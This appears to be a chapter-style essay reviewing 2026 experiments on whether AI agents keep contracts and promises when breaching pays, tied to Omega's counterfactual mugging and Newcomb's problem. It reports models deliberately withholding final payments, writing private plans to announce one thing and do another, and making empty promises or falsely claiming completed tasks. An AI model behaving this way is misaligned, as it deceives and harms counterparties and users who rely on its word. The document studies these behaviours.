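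Most plans are too complicated to print on a button. If the robot has only a few buttons and people might have thousands of goals, it has to decide which plans to offer. Heitzig and Potham suggest sorting the goals into as many groups as there are buttons, then finding the best plan for each group. Each goal then moves to the group whose plan serves it best, and the robot repeats these last two steps until little changes. Each button then stands for a plan that suits many goals fairly well. Someone with an unusual goal may not find a button that does quite what they want, but they can still tell what each one will do before they press it.

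## Do present AI agents keep their commitments when breaking them pays?

An AI agent with no Airlock checking its actions and no money in escrow keeps a bargain only if it chooses to. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested how often language models make that choice. They gave models contracts to perform or promises to keep, and made it profitable to break them.

### Eleven weeks of catering

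In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) built ContractSim, a simulated catering business. A customer agrees to buy pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer over 11 weeks. The customer pays in the odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in the even ones, so there are six payments and five deliveries, ending with a payment. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, part of an order may go missing and stored food spoils. Once the contract has begun, the two sides can't talk, renegotiate or ask for refunds, and no court or referee punishes a breach.

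The researchers generated 180 contracts and had three models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, perform each one as customer and as caterer. The other party was always one of three programs:

- The complier keeps the contract whatever the other side does.
- The conditional complier keeps the contract until the other side breaches it, then stops paying or delivering.
- The exploiter never pays or delivers anything.

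Including the games the programs played against each other, this came to 4,860 games. The table shows how the models did against the conditional complier. A customer's result is the money it has left plus the value of the dishes it received, and a caterer's result is its profit. The last column compares the model with the conditional complier in the same role.

| Role | Model | Breached first | Average result | Compared with the program |
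|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27% of games | $347 | +$3 |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | $356 | +$12 |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | $366 | +$22 |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | 42% | $54 | +$5 |
| Caterer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | $41 | −$8 |
| Caterer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | $55 | +$6 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until the caterer had made all five deliveries, then withheld the last payment. Before any breach by the caterer, it met its obligations in 83 per cent of payment weeks, about what we would expect of a customer that makes five payments out of six. An earlier breach would have been expensive because the caterer, a conditional complier, would have stopped cooking, but after the fifth delivery it had nothing left to withhold. A customer that never paid ended up with $200, compared with $344 for one that kept the contract.

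An agent that judges each act by its future effects would behave this way. In week 11, it is like Parfit's hitchhiker once he has reached town, because it has already received what it bargained for.

Claude Opus 5 stopped at a different point in one game that Sajja and colleagues describe. As caterer, it delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then deliberately breached the contract because it had calculated that losing the payment would cost less than cooking the food.

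Not every breach was deliberate. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the reasoning behind each first breach and classify its cause. Averaged over the three models, it judged 94 per cent of the customers' breaches deliberate and put the rest down to misreading the contract. The models differed much more as caterers. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 89 per cent of Claude Opus 5's breaches deliberate, but only 28 per cent of Gemini's, because Gemini had more often run short of ingredients or cash. On these figures, Gemini deliberately broke the contract in only about 4 per cent of its games as caterer, and Claude Opus 5 in about 37 per cent. These shares are rough, because one model sorted the breaches in a single pass and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as customer came with no usable reasoning.

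Another result suggests that difficulty was not the main cause of the breaches. The models' breach rate stayed much the same across contracts that a careful caterer would have a 55 to 95 per cent chance of fulfilling, and adding clauses that excused some shortfalls made little difference.

The models protected themselves fairly well. When the exploiter failed to pay or deliver, they stopped keeping their own side of the bargain in at least 89 per cent of games. Claude Opus 5 was the slowest to react when playing a caterer and lost about $20 on average before it stopped, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

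### What the models had been told to do

The prompt for caterers included the sentence "Your priority is maximizing your profit", and customers had a matching instruction about their own utility. The prompt didn't specify whether breaking the contract was acceptable. A model that withheld the last payment may therefore have been acting on its user's apparent wishes. These breach rates don't show that the models would break agreements without being told to prioritize their own profit or utility.

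They do show that the models often failed to treat a contract as a limit on how to pursue profit. The prompt also told them to perform the contract, and a purchasing manager given the same two instructions probably wouldn't take them as permission to leave the final invoice unpaid. Companies may well give their agents similar instructions without considering what the agents will do when keeping a contract would reduce profit.

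The models also hadn't made the agreements they broke. Each model read in its prompt that it had negotiated the contract, but a fresh copy received the finished text at the start of each game. A model that had spent 50 rounds bargaining over the terms might be more or less likely to keep them, and it is hard to guess which.

Sajja and colleagues then added single instructions to the prompt. One told the models to avoid being the first to break the contract and to plan ahead so that they wouldn't have to. Another told them that they were in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner. Breach rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent with these two kinds of instruction. Advice to plan ahead under uncertainty that didn't mention keeping the contract had no significant effect.

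The improvement cost the models money. With both instructions, the customers' results fell towards those of the complying program, so most of their loss was money they had been gaining by breach. The caterers' profits fell well below the program's. Keeping a catering contract when prices and deliveries are uncertain takes careful buying, and the models were probably worse at this than a program that had calculated the best order for every situation.

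The sentence about future contracts is described as an institutional incentive, but it was only a sentence, and no later contract depended on what the model did. If the model believed it, it had an ordinary reason to pay. Withholding the last payment gained GPT-5.6 Sol about $22, while each later contract would be worth about $144 more to an honest customer than having no contract. Suppose there is a chance *d* of another contract after each one, and the caterer never deals again with a customer that has cheated. By the same sum as for Omega's repeated game, the customer should pay when

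144 × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 22,

which means that *d* must be at least about 0.13. So the fall in breaches under this instruction doesn't show that the models will keep a bargain when breaking it pays. It shows that they breach less when they have reason to think it won't pay. The direct instruction not to breach is better evidence, since it left the profits from breach as they were.

ContractSim takes resolute choice as its standard of rational conduct, on the grounds that nobody would sign a contract with a partner they expected to cheat them. Sajja and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't cover every breach. Suppose a caterer is due six payments of $25 and will spend $100 on ingredients. If the customer withholds the last payment, the caterer's profit falls from $50 to $25. That is still better than no contract, so the caterer might sign even if it foresaw the breach. A customer who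 plans to withhold only a small last payment may therefore get the contract without being honest, and would need some other reason to pay in full.

The models also behaved differently when the researchers kept the structure of the game but retold one of its high-uncertainty versions as a contract for cleaning hotels or for hosting AI models. The figures below combine both roles and all three opposing programs.

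| Model | Breached first, catering | Hotel cleaning | AI hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | 44% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 63% | 70% |

The sums were 100 times larger in the hotel version and 1,000 times larger in the hosting version, so the story or the stakes could explain the change. Either way, a business that had watched Claude Opus 5 run a catering contract would have underestimated how often it would break a hosting contract.

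### Promises that somebody else wrote

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on much simpler decisions, using six games. In each game, all the players announce what they will do and then choose in private, with no penalty for breaking an announcement. In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally. Each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, because the others pay for most of it, but they would all be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one.

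The researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models write their own. They went through every possible combination for groups of three, four and five players, and asked the model what it would now do. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases. In games with only two possible actions, they departed from it in more than 70 per cent of the cases where they could gain by doing so.

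The 56.6 per cent figure is an average over every combination, including many in which keeping the promise would be foolish. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the whole group suffers a large loss unless one player accepts a smaller one. If all the players have announced that they won't volunteer, a model that volunteers anyway is counted as breaking its word, even though it saves everyone, itself included. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted the broken promises by who gained from them, and found that most served the model's own interest. Models with similar overall rates of promise-breaking differed a good deal in whether they also harmed the group.

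The researchers argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break one of its own too. This seems doubtful, because people often feel less bound by a promise that someone else wrote for them. A model might also treat an assigned announcement as just another fact about the game.

The models' written reasoning gives some support to that second possibility. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises on a scale from not mentioning the announcement to discussing the breach strategically. Most of the models usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. They appear to have worked out which action had the highest payoff and chosen it. What a model writes may not reflect everything that led to its choice, but the distinction matters to a designer because a reminder might help an agent that never considers its promise and is less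 likely to help one that considers it and decides to break it.

### Promises that the models made themselves

In a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 write their own announcements. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent first wrote a private plan stating what it intended to do and what it would announce. It then made its announcement, heard the others' and acted. After each round, the agents saw the results and rated how much they trusted one another.

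How often a model broke its announcements varied widely between games. When all five agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, they never broke an announcement in Weakest Link, where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, but broke 62 per cent in the Volunteer's Dilemma. GPT-5.2 broke 15 per cent in Weakest Link and 97 per cent in the Diner's Dilemma. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate ranged from 10 to 99 per cent. A potential partner would therefore learn very little from a single figure for how often a model keeps its word.

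Most of the breaches were planned. In the games where GPT-5.2 and Llama broke nearly all their announcements, more than 90 per cent of the breaches matched a private plan to announce one thing and do another. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5 per cent were planned, so its choice mostly changed after the announcement. The plans are text that the models produced on request, so they show that a model could state the deception beforehand, but not that the plan caused its later action.

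A planned deception can be harmless. In the Diner's Dilemma, five copies of Llama broke their word in 98 per cent of cases by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They scored 2.99 on average, close to the maximum for a group whose members all order the same dish. Five copies of GPT-5.2 broke their word nearly as often, but they ordered the expensive dish and scored 2.00. The rate of broken promises alone would not distinguish the two groups.

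Some models became more honest as they played. All the copies of Claude Opus 4.6 broke their first announcement in the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6 per cent did so in the second round, and the rate then stayed between 12 and 28 per cent. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, both Claude and GPT-5.2 broke almost every announcement at the start but kept most of them by the end. GPT-5.2 never improved in the Diner's Dilemma, however. The models that improved may have learned that honesty benefits them when they meet the same players again, as Korff's traveller could. In these games they were least honest in the first round, which is closer to a bargain with a stranger.

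Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same game. Some models treated announcements as binding and planned around them, while others treated them as cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty and commit nobody. As a result, some agents earned lower payoffs than others from the first round, and the gap remained after ten rounds. An agent that keeps its own promises can still lose money by assuming that agents from other companies do the same.

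### When breaking a promise has consequences

The models in ContractSim only read that they might lose future business if they breached a contract. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, made punishment part of the game, but they tested older models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it contributes. Keeping all 20 leaves it 13.6 tokens better off than contributing them all.

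One of the five agents is a manager, which can spend its tokens to punish another agent. Each token it spends takes three from that agent, so spending five is enough to cancel the gain from keeping all one's tokens. Grok 3 contributed something in only 16 per cent of cases without a manager and in every case with one. Qwen Plus never contributed without a manager and did so in 56 to 76 per cent of cases with one, but 13 to 33 per cent of its promises were still false because it gave less than it said it would. The manager's power to punish seems to have changed what Qwen did with its tokens more than the reliability of its promises.

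These figures rest on a lenient standard, because an agent that contributed a single token counted as cooperating. When the researchers made punishment anonymous, most of the models broke more promises. GPT-4o, which had been completely honest, began to break promises at a rate of 2.4 per cent. The change is small, but it suggests that some of the honesty under a manager depended on the details of enforcement and that designers can't count on it elsewhere.

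### Promises that the agent had no means to keep

An agent can fail to keep a promise without deciding to break it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises like "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it. They call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out. Someone who knows the agent's setup can identify an empty promise as soon as the agent makes it, but can identify a broken one only later.

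The researchers collected 293 requests for something to happen after the conversation, such as a reminder, a call back from a colleague or a summary the next morning. They gave these requests to models in five set-ups. One had no tools, one had tools that couldn't help with later tasks, such as a calculator, and the other three each added one useful ability: scheduling, memory or passing work to a human team.

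When four small open-weight models had no tools and no description of their situation, 45.9 per cent of their replies contained an empty promise or a false claim to have already done the task. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, was 4.4 per cent. It mostly asked questions or told users how to get what they wanted themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. The judging process agreed reasonably well with human labels overall and tended to report too many failures.

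Telling the small models the facts about their situation cut their failures nearly in half when they couldn't do what the user had asked, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. The usual failure with a scheduler was to promise a reminder and never set one. Every model did this at least sometimes, including GPT-6.1 Sol. Setting the reminder is a modest form of precommitment because, unlike a promise alone, it ensures that the task will start at the right time without waiting for the user to write again.

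The difference matters for interpreting the other experiments. In the public-promise games, an agent could always do what it had announced, so every departure was a breach. In ContractSim, a caterer can fail because it made a bad promise and ran out of basil, or because it broke a good one by saving basil it could have used. When the three models negotiated contracts with each other, more than a fifth of the contracts they agreed left even a careful caterer with a more than 5 per cent chance of failing. None included an optional clause for what should happen if the caterer failed, unless the researchers had prompted the models to consider one.

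The remedies differ too. A company can prevent many empty promises by checking what its agent can do before the agent replies. Tang and colleagues reduced failures by having a checker flag replies with such promises for rewriting. This kind of check would not have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from withholding the last payment, because the model had the money.

### How far these games are from Omega's

None of these experiments tests a counterfactual mugging. In ContractSim, a customer that withholds the last payment cheats someone who has done the work, whereas an agent that refuses to pay Omega wrongs nobody. A model that kept every contract might still refuse to give Omega $100, and on Gauthier's account of promises it would be right to refuse.

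The experiments also lack a predictor. The conditional complier responds only to what a model has already done, and it starts work without predicting what the model will do in the last week. A customer that plans to withhold the final payment therefore loses nothing by planning to. To test the argument for binding, the researchers would have to let the caterer predict the customer's conduct and refuse the contract if it expects not to be paid in full. GPT-5.6 Sol's habit might then cost it far more than the $22 it gained.

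If a model pays after tails in Omega's game with probability *p*, and Omega gives it the prize on heads with the same probability, its expected gain before the toss is $4,950 × *p*. A model that paid 10 per cent of the time, as often as GPT-5.6 Sol kept its contracts as a customer, would gain $495 on average. One that paid 97 per cent of the time, about as often as the most reliable of the instructed models kept theirs, would gain about $4,800. But the rates varied so much from one ordinary game to another that there is no good reason to expect those from the catering game to hold in Omega's.

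A researcher could stage the mugging more faithfully for a language model than for a person. They could ask fresh copies of the model for the $100 many times, use the share that pay as Omega's forecast, and then toss the coin. It would be harder to give the model something it cares about losing and to convince it that the offer is real.

Asking a model whether it would pay, or how many boxes it would take in Newcomb's problem, is much easier than testing what it does, but tells us less. The model may simply repeat an argument from the years of online debate in its training data, and its answer may be a poor guide to its conduct. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) found a gap between words and conduct in *From Apology to Action*. They told pairs of agents how an earlier round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone, let them apologise, and then asked them to choose again. Mistral Large 3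 apologised after its partner had exploited it, yet went on defecting even when the partner cooperated. After one agent had exploited the other, apologies with an offer of compensation led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not between copies of Claude Opus 4.8 or of Mistral. This is only indirect evidence about commitments, because an apology isn't a promise and the compensation didn't affect anyone's final score. It is still a reason to test what models do when Omega asks them to pay, as well as what they say they would do.

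The rates will also go out of date quickly. Developers have already released newer models than the three that played ContractSim, including Claude Opus 5.5, which sorted the breaches. Newer models may keep contracts more often, or they may be better at spotting when a breach would benefit them.

An instruction in a prompt doesn't bind a model, even if it works well. The model still chooses each payment, and in ContractSim models kept committing some breaches after the researchers told them not to. The other party usually can't see the prompt, and the company that wrote it can delete the instruction whenever breach looks profitable. Sajja and colleagues expect that companies may even encourage their agents to breach for the extra money. By contrast, when copies of Kimi K2 played through programs, each program fixed how its author would play before the game began.
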